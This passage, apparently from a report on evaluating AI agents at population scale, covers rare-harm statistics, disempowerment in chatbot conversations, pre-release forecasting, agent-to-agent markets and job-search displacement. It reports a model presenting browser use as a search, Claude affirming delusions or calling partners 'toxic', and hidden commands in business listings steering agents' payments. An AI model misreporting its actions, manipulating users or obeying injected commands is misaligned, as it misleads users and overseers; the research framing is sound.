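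Suppose one person lets an agent make 600 decisions in a month and none causes harm. If the decisions are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3/600, or one harmful decision in 200. If a hundred million users each let an agent make that many decisions, that rate would mean 300 million harmful decisions a month.

A month without cases doesn't rule out that total, but the total would be a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using the upper bound to be cautious can backfire when that number is used in further calculations. It recommends combining the trial with whatever else is known. If the 20 people in the pilot had used the system that Luettgau and colleagues tested, the sensible estimate would pool the two groups, giving 22 cases in 2,322 people, or 0.95 per cent. This is only a hundredth of a percentage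 point lower than the estimate without the pilot.

Drug regulators face a similar difficulty. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance uses the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that did not appear in the trials but that doctors reported after approval. A very rare side effect can then look more common than it is, because the bound depends on the size of the trials.

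### Why 600 decisions are not 600 trials

The rule of three assumes independent samples of the population, but one person's decisions all involve the same bank, the same family and the same way of giving instructions. If the agent handles this person's bank statements correctly on Monday, it will very probably do so on Tuesday, so the second success adds little information about people who use other banks.

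An agent might make a harmful mistake in one decision in ten for 1 per cent of users, because it misreads their bank's statements, and none for other users. Across all users, one decision in 1,000 would be harmful. If a developer checked one decision from each of 600 random users, the chance of finding no mistakes would be 0.999^600, or 55 per cent. If all 600 decisions came from one random user, the chance would be 99 per cent, because 99 users in 100 never have the problem.

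Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of observations from each person or group, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of all the variation that lies between people. In the example the ICC is about 0.1 and the design effect about 60, so the 600 decisions contain about as much information as 10 independent ones. The upper bound is then roughly 26 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. Years of further decisions by the same person would hardly help, since they could never count for much more than 10. Vaccine researchers make the same correction when they randomise groups of people who are in contact with one another. In a plan modelled on an Ebola trial, *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* counts 600 cases of disease as only 150.

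The bound of one in 200 is more reasonable for the person who ran the trial, because the mistakes that matter to them are those that arise with their own bank and family. It still assumes that next month's decisions will resemble this month's. Summer Yue's test of OpenClaw on a toy inbox did not meet that condition. A user who notices that the agent is bad at booking trains and stops asking it to will also have a cleaner record than one who has not yet noticed.

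### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Once a system is in mass use, its developer can look for rare harms directly. Anthropic searched about 1.5 million consumer conversations with its model Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, for signs of what *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls situational disempowerment. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

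Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could persuade this person that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about the trees, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS is not disempowered. Testing for disempowerment under this definition is close to testing whether a system serves its users' considered interests, the first condition of population-wide alignment.

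A transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using another Claude model to rate each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might leave all moral judgement to Claude. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

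Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality was the most common kind, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic gives rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. Someone who had one conversation a day for a month would have about a 98 per cent chance of having no such conversations.

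About 40 per cent of the conversations in these averages were about computer programming, which carried little risk. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. The 1 in 1,300 is not comparable with the UK trial's 22 in 2,302, partly because nearly everyone in that trial was discussing a personal matter and partly because the trial defined harm differently.

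The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If each user has one conversation a day, 1 in 1,300 comes to 0.28 severe conversations per user per year. If these were spread randomly across users, about a quarter of users would have at least one within a year. If they came in runs of 50 to the same people, only about 1 user in 180 would be affected, but each of them would be much worse off. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so their data do not show how severe conversations are distributed across users.

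### Users liked the conversations that put them at risk

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reviewer's approval is therefore poor evidence that this kind of harm is absent, and may even be slight evidence that it is present. However, users choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

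Approval ratings were below average for conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement. Some had sent Claude-written messages to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it still gave above-average ratings. Someone who now believes in a conspiracy does not regret acting on that belief because they have not noticed that anything went wrong.

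The study found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had taken regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since a user who regrets a message the next day has little reason to return to the chat and mention it. The advice can also harm non-users. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side, and told the user to leave.

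The training for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o included user ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's own training signal had a similar bias, using a preference model, which scores answers by how highly people would probably rate them. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and selected the answer that the preference model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The result is better than the thumbs-up ratings suggest, but it also means that the signal did little to discourage such answers.

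The measure suits chatbots better than life-managing agents. It counts a user who "outsources many decisions and actions across domains" as a severe case of potential action distortion, but that is largely what these agents are for. On the same scale, an agent's most contented users would show high potential for disempowerment, and researchers would have to ask them later whether they stood by what the agent had done.

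### From a small test to a large release

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can learn more about rare failures from a small test before release than the rule of three allows. A language model's answers vary, so a question that gets a safe answer today may get a dangerous one when asked again. Jones and colleagues call a question's chance of producing the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Two questions may both get safe answers in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion. Asking each question many times can reveal the difference.

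The method looks at how this probability rises among the riskiest questions. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest questions in the test. In other words, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by the same fraction. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions shows that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1 per cent and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 per cent. The value of −ln Q has then fallen by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third.

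| One question in | −ln Q | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% | forecast |

Harm can also become likely even when no single question is especially dangerous. If each of 10,000 questions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63 per cent.

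Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all the test sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the riskiest ten, were too low 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe to release. Even when a forecast of 1 per cent is within a factor of ten, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. That is precise enough to identify a serious problem but not to predict how many people it will affect.

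The method assumes that the questions people ask after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where this assumption fails, and they note that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for more capable models. If a pilot's volunteers ask an agent to plan dinner parties and later users ask it to deal with debt collectors, the forecast will miss the risks of the later requests, however accurate it is for dinner parties.

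Within that limit, a developer could apply the idea to a single-user trial by running the agent through a simulated copy of each of the month's 600 decisions 100 times. A decision that the agent got right in the real month might go wrong in 3 of the 100 repeats, which would make its clean record less reassuring. The results would still cover only the kinds of decisions that arose for this user.

Repeating every question many times takes a lot of computation, but newer methods need fewer attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one that alters the model to produce harmful answers more often, samples from the altered version and corrects for the alteration. It can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a given question from 500 samples, whereas 500 safe answers from the original model would only give an upper bound of about 1 in 170.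 *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often artificially generated prompts cause extreme behaviour, such as enormously long answers. The estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution that they do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Forecasts checked against real use

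OpenAI has compared such forecasts with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last reply with one from the new model. They counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions before looking at the data from real use.

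OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several releases, the typical prediction of how often a model would misbehave was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. But for the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better estimate in eight cases.

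These results offer some support for the assumption about future queries. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulation, changes in what people asked would have caused errors of no more than a factor of about 2.5. But the results come from one chatbot replacing a similar one, used by largely the same public. Williams and colleagues warn that they do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as going from answering questions to paying bills.

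OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Across a hundred million messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would happen nearly 500 times.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change the world around them. Williams and colleagues tried simulating a coding agent's work using about 120,000 records of its use by OpenAI employees. A second model simulated the files and services the agent would have used, and with enough background information, an AI judge found the results almost indistinguishable from real records. A coding agent gets its responses mostly from software, much of which the developer can copy. A life-managing agent also gets responses from receptionists, relatives and other people's agents, and another agent's reply may depend on how many other agents are making the same request.

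## Project Deal: 69 people whose agents traded with one another

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a market in which every participant had an agent and the agents dealt only with one another. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and had Claude interview each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

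The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software picked them in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or accept one. They could not consult their owners, and the owners could not intervene. In the market whose results were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Presumably his agent had learned from the interview that he liked snowboarding but not that he had a board.

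### Four copies of one market

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, all based on the same interviews. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50 per cent chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones, but participants did not know this, or how the four differed, until they had answered a survey.

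This design compares the same person, with the same goods and instructions, under two models. No reviewer of Muse could make that comparison. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, and the average person took part in only about five. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. One buyer got a broken folding bike from the same seller for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and for $65 when Opus was.

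Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overstated, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities. The share of listed items that sold was about 7 percentage points higher for Opus agents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

How people told their agents to bargain made no detectable difference. According to the blogger dgallitelli, who read the technical appendix, about 41 per cent of participants asked for aggressive tactics. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the advantage fell to about a dollar, which could easily have been chance. Someone who tested only their own aggressive agent would have seen the good prices and attributed them to the aggression.

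### What the participants noticed

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, but the scale may have hidden their sense of unfairness. If its two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, sellers who thought they had received too little and buyers who thought they had paid too much would score on opposite sides of 4, and the average could stay near 4 even if they all felt cheated.

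The survey also asked participants to rank their four bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. If the model had no bearing on people's preferences, each answer would be like a coin toss. The expected number preferring Opus would be 14, with a standard deviation of

√(28 × ½ × ½) ≈ 2.6.

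Twenty-eight coin tosses split 17 to 11 or more unevenly about 34 per cent of the time. The split would have had to be at least 20 to 8 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

This result does not show that people were indifferent, because even if 70 per cent of all users would prefer the Opus result, a sample of 28 would produce a significant split only about half the time. People rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale. The reported p-value implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.3 lower to 0.7 higher, which rules out a large difference in satisfaction but not a modest one.

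The participants also had more information than ordinary users would, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets. Someone with one agent in one market sees only that a broken bike sold for $38, and may be delighted. A single-user trial that relies on user satisfaction would therefore be unlikely to detect a loss of two or three dollars per deal, about a fifth of the median price.

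### When both sides have the better model

Suppose the owner of a lamp values it at $5 and a buyer values it at $20. A sale at any price in between creates $15 of benefit, and the price only determines how the two people share it. Whatever a better bargainer gains on the price, the other side loses.

The table shows the results when different models traded with each other in the mixed markets. The average prices and counts come from dgallitelli. The last column applies Anthropic's same-item estimates to an item that would sell for $20 if both sides used Haiku.

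| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Deals | Average price | Same item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | 93 | $24.18 | $22.68 |
| Opus | Opus | 115 | $18.63 | $20.23 |
| Haiku | Haiku | 52 | $19.69 | $20.00 |
| Haiku | Opus | 104 | $18.84 | $17.55 |

An Opus seller got $5.55 more on average from a Haiku buyer than from an Opus buyer. More than half of that gap probably comes from differences in the goods, since changing the buyer's model moved the price of the same item by only $2.45. In the raw averages, Haiku sellers even got slightly more than Opus sellers did from Opus buyers, which bargaining skill can hardly explain.

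Now take a person who sells three items and buys three in a market where everyone has Haiku. If only this person switches to Opus, the gain is

3 × $2.68 + 3 × $2.45 = $15.39,

and it comes out of the other traders' pockets. If everyone else then switches too, each item costs $0.23 more than it did at the start. The person gains 69 cents on the three sales and loses 69 cents on the three purchases, so the whole $15.39 is gone (in the notation for one-person trials, the interference term is −$15.39). The first user measured the advantage correctly, but it was an advantage over people with a weaker agent, and once everyone has upgraded there are no such people left.

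However, a person who keeps Haiku while everyone else moves to Opus ends up $15.39 worse off than when everyone had Haiku. If Opus cost $10 more, each person would be right to pay for it, but together they would spend $690 to change each person's outcome by no more than a few cents an item.

Extra deals are different, because they can benefit both sides. The counts imply an average of 182 deals in the mixed markets and 209 in the all-Opus ones, so giving everyone a better agent may create trades that would not otherwise happen. But the two all-Opus markets had identical set-ups and still produced 186 and 232 deals, so the difference between the averages could be luck. In the mixed markets, Opus users presumably made some of their extra deals in place of Haiku users, since a seller with one bike can sell it only once.

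A stronger model does not always bargain harder for its user. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining in supply chains and left out deals in which one side accepted a loss. Buyers with the small model GPT-4o-mini earned an average of $3,349 per deal, while those with the far more capable GPT-5.2 earned $2,059, because the stronger model tended towards even splits.

An even outcome can also conflict with the user's interests. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a sequel in which employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, while some cooperative agents accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. A trial that followed only one of those owners would record a failure, although the group may have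 been better off. The report adds that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers reconcile a client's interests with a fair outcome.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews two proposed remedies for unequal agents: guaranteeing everybody a basic agent, and giving agents credentials so that they deal only with agents of similar ability. Project Deal's estimates suggest that credentials would work well for prices, since a pair of Haiku agents and a pair of Opus agents settle on prices within 23 cents of each other. But credentials would also divide the market, so a Haiku user could no longer buy a bike from an Opus user. According to the paper, a solution probably won't come easily, but agents are also likely to reduce another inequality, the power that online platforms have over their users. If so, a person with a mediocre agent might lose a little to other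 people's agents and still be better off than before.

### Colleagues and simulated strangers

The volunteers worked for Anthropic, which makes the agents, and the company says they had a "possibly abnormal willingness" to let AI influence their lives. They would also see one another again. One asked Claude to be generous because the buyers would be co-workers and he did not want a reputation as a haggler. Strangers have less reason to be kind or honest, and companies that trade all day have more reason to look for weaknesses in other people's agents. Practical Ecommerce doubts that better agents would earn online sellers much more, because haggling skill matters less where prices are fixed.

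Project Deal also had no comparison market without agents. It compares one model with another, but it cannot show whether the 69 people did better than they would have with an office noticeboard. Nobody traded for themselves alongside the agents either, so it provides no evidence about how people without an agent would fare in such a market. According to dgallitelli, Anthropic did not preregister its analysis and has not released the data.

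Microsoft has studied a market of strangers by simulating one. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave agents to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored every purchase by

utility = value × fit − price,

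where the value is twice the usual price of the items, and fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A customer who wants an $11 plate of flautas with live music, and pays $10 for it, scores 22 − 10 = 12. If there is no music, the score is −10. Because the researchers invented the customers, they could calculate the best possible result and see how far the agents fell short. Nobody could do this in Project Deal, since nobody knows how much a person really wanted 19 ping-pong balls.

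When the agents received the three best matches, those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the lists of results were longer. With 100 results instead of 3, the customers' total utility fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A trial in a small town with three garages could therefore overstate how well an agent would do in a city with a hundred.

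The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever took the third. If the offers are similar, a single customer loses little by this and gets dinner sooner. But if every customer's agent does it, a restaurant gains more by answering faster than by cooking better or charging less. In time all the customers could end up with worse food, and nobody could find the cause by looking at one customer's results.

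Some businesses tried to cheat by putting fake awards or hidden commands to the agent in their descriptions. The hidden commands often led agents using GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to these businesses, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may well resist better, though attackers will improve too.

The simulation has no people in it and gives each agent a complete and accurate description of its customer's needs, so it cannot show whether an agent understands what its user wants. In Project Swap, agents had to learn people's tastes from a five-minute chat. When they judged which of two books was better, they agreed with their owners 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic found that the book market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about people, and that bad trading contributed little.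 The simulated market was also static. No restaurant learned to reply faster, so Bansal and colleagues did not observe a race for speed, which is a prediction from the agents' habits.

### Whether agents make people's choices alike

After her week of AI advice, Kashmir Hill complained that it was turning her into a "Basic B". Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) took the title of *The Basic B**** Effect* from that remark and tested the idea in two studies. They distinguish between distinctiveness, which is how unusual a person's choices are compared with other people's, and diversity, which is how varied that person's choices are.

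The first study used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans followed. GPT-4o chose between pairs of pages followed by the same person, and the researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. A generic agent, with no information about the person, favoured popular pages, which lowered distinctiveness by 0.21 standard deviations. An agent given the person's age, gender, ten other pages and a summary of their posts lowered it by only 0.08, but narrowed the range of topics more than the generic agent did. These effects are small, partly because the agent could only choose among pages the person already followed.

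In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues, containing 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. GPT-5-mini then chose the same number for each of them. The researchers measured distinctiveness by how unpopular the items were on sites such as Goodreads. They measured diversity in two ways. One was how evenly the choices were spread over genres,

H = −Σ p_j log p_j / log k,

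where p_j is the share of choices in genre j and k is the number of genres. Twelve films spread equally over six genres score 1, twelve action films score 0, and eight action films with four dramas score about 0.36. The other measure was how much the items' descriptions differed in content.

The table gives the gap between the agents' choices and people's own, in standard deviations.

| What the agent knew, and how it chose | Distinctiveness | Spread over genres | Variety of content |
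|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, all at once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Summary of ChatGPT history, all at once | +0.74 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Summary of ChatGPT history, one at a time | +0.57 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| Earlier picks, all at once | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Earlier picks, one at a time | +0.49 | −1.58 | −1.04 |

The generic agent made far more conventional choices than people made for themselves, though each person's list was a little more varied than their own. Personalised agents usually made less conventional choices than people did, but each list covered a narrower range. The lists narrowed most when the agent knew a person's earlier picks and added one item at a time. This setup is also the closest to how a life-managing agent would work, since it would book this Friday's film knowing what its user had watched on previous Fridays.

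The distinctiveness score measures how popular an item already is, not how many other people's agents chose it. This weakness matters for mass use, because if personalised agents all favour the same little-known documentary, every user's list looks distinctive until the documentary becomes a hit. Most of the personalised agents also failed to preserve differences between people. Someone with unusually obscure taste was generally no more likely than anyone else to get an obscure list.

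As with ChatGPT's flattery, users cannot tell that they are all getting similar things without seeing what other people get. They could in principle notice their own choices narrowing, but someone who has enjoyed ten crime podcasts in a row does not see the history podcast they would otherwise have tried.

Sameness is less clearly harmful. Matz and colleagues measured what the agents chose, but not whether anybody enjoyed it. Films are often popular because people like them, and watching what one's friends watch has its own value. People's own choices were also about one standard deviation less distinctive than random picks from the catalogue, and nobody would want an agent to pick at random. If a user is content with a conventional list and would remain so after seeing the alternatives, the agent has served that user's considered interests.

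The case for harm is stronger when one person's choice affects what others can have. Suppose 1,000 people go out on a Friday in a town with ten equally good restaurants, each with 120 seats. If they spread out evenly, everyone gets a seat. If agents send 600 of them to the best-known restaurant, 480 have to go elsewhere or go home, even though each agent made a sensible recommendation. With savings products, a flaw in one fund hurts more people when every agent has picked it. Books and films involve no queue and little risk, but a novelist whom no agent recommends may not get to write a second novel.

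Matz and colleagues suggest letting users set how adventurous their agent should be. That would help someone who feels stuck with crime podcasts, but it would probably do less for the collective problem. A person who tries an unknown novel bears the whole risk of not enjoying it, while much of the benefit goes to later readers who learn whether the book is any good. Users who choose the setting that suits themselves would therefore tend to make their agents less adventurous than would be best for everyone else.

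## When one person's gain is another's loss: job-search help and social media

Suppose 100 people apply for 50 identical jobs, and employers hire applicants in the order they apply. Everyone is equally quick, so each person has a 50 per cent chance of getting a job. Then one of them gets an AI agent that applies within seconds of a vacancy appearing, which raises that person's chance to nearly 100 per cent. The other 99 compete for 49 jobs, so their chance falls to 49.5 per cent. None of them would notice a loss of half a point, but together the 99 losses equal the user's gain. If all 100 people get the agent, they are equally quick again and each is back at 50 per cent.

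A single-user trial would report the gain of 50 points, and for that user it would be right. The interference term is −50 and the mass effect is zero. A larger trial that randomised people within the town would be even more misleading:

| Applicants with the agent | Chance with it | Chance without it | Gap a trial would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 49.5% | 50.5 points |
| 20 | 100% | 37.5% | 62.5 points |
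| 50 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 80 | 62.5% | 0% | 62.5 points |
| 100 | 50% | no one left | none |

The agent looks most effective when half the applicants have it, because by then the applicants without it, who serve as the comparison group, have lost every job. An A/B test is misleading in the same way if its two groups compete with each other. To measure how much the agent hurts applicants who don't have it, researchers also need a town where nobody has it.

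### The French job-placement experiment

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues studied such towns in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012; journal version 2013). From 2007, the French Ministry of Labour paid private agencies to help graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Each graduate got a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week and look for suitable vacancies. An agency could earn up to 2,100 euros per person, most of it only if the person found a job with a contract of at least six months and stayed in work.

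The researchers sorted 235 areas, each with its own public employment office, into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they drew lots to decide what share of each area's eligible job seekers would be offered help: none, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. They then drew lots within each area to choose who got the offers. This two-stage randomisation let them measure how people with an offer fared compared with neighbours who had none. They could also measure how the offers affected those neighbours, by comparing job seekers without offers across areas.

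The table shows the effects, in percentage points, on having a stable job eight months after the draw, among people who were out of work when it took place. A stable job means a permanent contract or one of at least six months. In areas with no offers, 37.6 per cent had a stable job. "Weak labour markets" covers people in areas of high unemployment who entered the experiment as the 2008 recession approached.

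| Comparison | Everyone | Weak labour markets | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, against no offer in the same areas | +2.5 | +6.6 | +1.5 |
| No offer, against areas with no programme | −2.1 | −7.7 | −0.9 |
| Offer, against areas with no programme | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

In weak labour markets, people with an offer did no better than they would have done if the programme had not existed. The gap between them and people without an offer opened because those without one did much worse. An ordinary trial would have produced only the top row, where the programme appears to work more than four times as well in weak labour markets as elsewhere, and a minister might reasonably have sent more money to those areas.

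Only 43 per cent of these job seekers took up the offer. Crépon and colleagues estimate that taking part raised a person's chance of a stable job by 3.6 points compared with areas that had no programme, though this could be chance. If people who ignored the offer lost the same 2.1 points as people who never had one, the average across everyone with an offer is

0.43 × 3.6 − 0.57 × 2.1 ≈ 0.35,

which agrees with the 0.3 in the table.

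For every 1,000 participants, there were about 2,300 people in the same areas who received no help. By these estimates, 36 of the participants found a stable job because of the programme, and 48 of the other people missed out on one. An ordinary trial would have produced an estimate of 57 extra jobs. The help cost 585 euros more per person than the usual service, so each job would have seemed to cost about 10,000 euros. That was already a lot for a job found about four months sooner, because after a year people who had been offered the help were no more likely to be in stable work than people who hadn't.

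### How firm the losses are

The 95 per cent interval for the 2.1-point loss runs from a loss of about 4.6 points to a gain of 0.4. The 48 missed jobs could therefore be more than 100, or none, and Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the net loss too seriously. They conclude more cautiously that they cannot rule out that the programme had no net benefit.

If the losses came from competition, they should grow with the share of people offered help. The estimated losses did grow, from 1.2 points where 25 per cent of eligible graduates had an offer to 2.6 where half did and 3.9 where 75 per cent did. But each figure has a margin of error of 3 to 5 points, so the pattern may be due to chance. The experiment had little power to test for it, because eligible graduates made up only 19 per cent of young job seekers on average. Raising the share with an offer from 25 to 75 per cent therefore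 extended offers to fewer than one in ten young job seekers, and many of them turned the help down.

The evidence is stronger for some groups. Men without an offer lost 4.3 points, while women lost 1.0, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers had not expected this difference and have no solid explanation for it, so it deserves less weight than the result for weak labour markets, which their theory predicted. However, the difference between weak labour markets and others is only just statistically significant.

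The true loss could also be larger than the estimate. The survey covered only graduates, but a graduate with a caseworker may take a job from someone without a degree. The researchers raise this possibility in their slides on the experiment, *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012), where they ask whether they looked at the right labour market. Earlier research is divided. Crépon and colleagues cite an evaluation of a British programme for unemployed young people that found no significant harm to those outside it, and a Danish trial that found hints of substantial harm.

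### When employers create more jobs

In the queue of 100 applicants, the number of jobs never changes, though real employers may hire more people when good applicants are easier to find. Suppose help makes half of the 100 applicants twice as effective at searching, and each person's chance of getting a job is proportional to their effectiveness. The 50 people with help then contribute 100 units of search and the other 50 contribute 50, for a total of 150.

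| Jobs filled | Chance with help | Chance without help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| 60 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 75 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

If employers fill 75 jobs, nobody loses, and the full gap in employment between job seekers with and without help is a benefit of the help. If they fill only 50, the help has just changed who gets the jobs. Researchers running a trial inside the town would measure a large benefit in both cases.

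Standard economic models of job search predict the bottom row, because employers in these models open new posts in proportion to the increase in job seeking. Crépon and colleagues use a model in which each extra worker adds a little less to a firm's output, so employers open some new posts but not enough to keep pace. In a slump they open hardly any, because a shortage of work limits hiring and applicants are already easy to find. That fits the French results, in which people who weren't offered help lost most in weak labour markets and had no clear loss elsewhere.

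### Two-stage trials of AI agents

A developer or a government could test an AI agent in the same way. It would offer the agent to no adults in some towns, a quarter of adults in others, and so on up to all adults, then survey both users and non-users about waiting times, prices paid, missed appointments and how their days went.

A trial could use 100 towns of 10,000 adults each, with 20 towns at each of the five shares. Half of the million adults would get the offer. If they all accepted and the agent cost $20 a month, the lower of Muse's paid rates, six months would cost 500,000 × $120 = $60 million. Interviewing 500 people in each town before and after the trial, at $30 an interview, would add $3 million. For a company that intended to release the agent anyway, little of the $60 million would be an extra cost. Its main extra costs would come from the interviews and from delaying the release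 in some towns.

The number of towns matters more than the number of people. If the towns' average well-being scores vary by about 2 points for unrelated reasons, the standard error of a comparison between two sets of 20 towns is 2 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.6. The trial would then detect a loss of 2 points to non-users nearly nine times out of ten. With four towns in each set, the standard error would be 1.4, and the trial would miss the same loss more often than not, however many people it interviewed.

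A trial by workplace would be cheaper. With 100 workplaces of 200 people, agents for half the staff would cost $1.2 million, and interviewing everyone twice would cost another $1.2 million. But the trial would detect only competition between colleagues, such as for meeting rooms, popular holiday dates or a manager's time. A garage's customers work all over town, so the trial would miss most of the competition for its appointments.

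The unit has to contain the people who compete with one another. The French areas met this condition fairly well, because only 17 per cent of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. A town is a sensible unit for dentists and restaurants, but it is too small for concert tickets that people across the country try to buy at once.

If only a third of people accept the agent, even towns where everyone is offered it will also provide little evidence about universal use. Towns without agents are becoming hard to find, too. Any adult in the United States can already get Muse for free, so an American trial could only compare towns with more and fewer users. A clean comparison requires randomising towns before an agent reaches the country.

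Non-users in the towns with many agents might lose out because of the experiment without having agreed to it, as some French graduates probably did. An ordinary release would expose them to the same loss without anyone measuring it.

### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

A much cheaper method is to ask people what a product is worth to them if others keep it, and what it is worth if others give it up too. In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students these questions about TikTok and Instagram (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024; journal version 2025).

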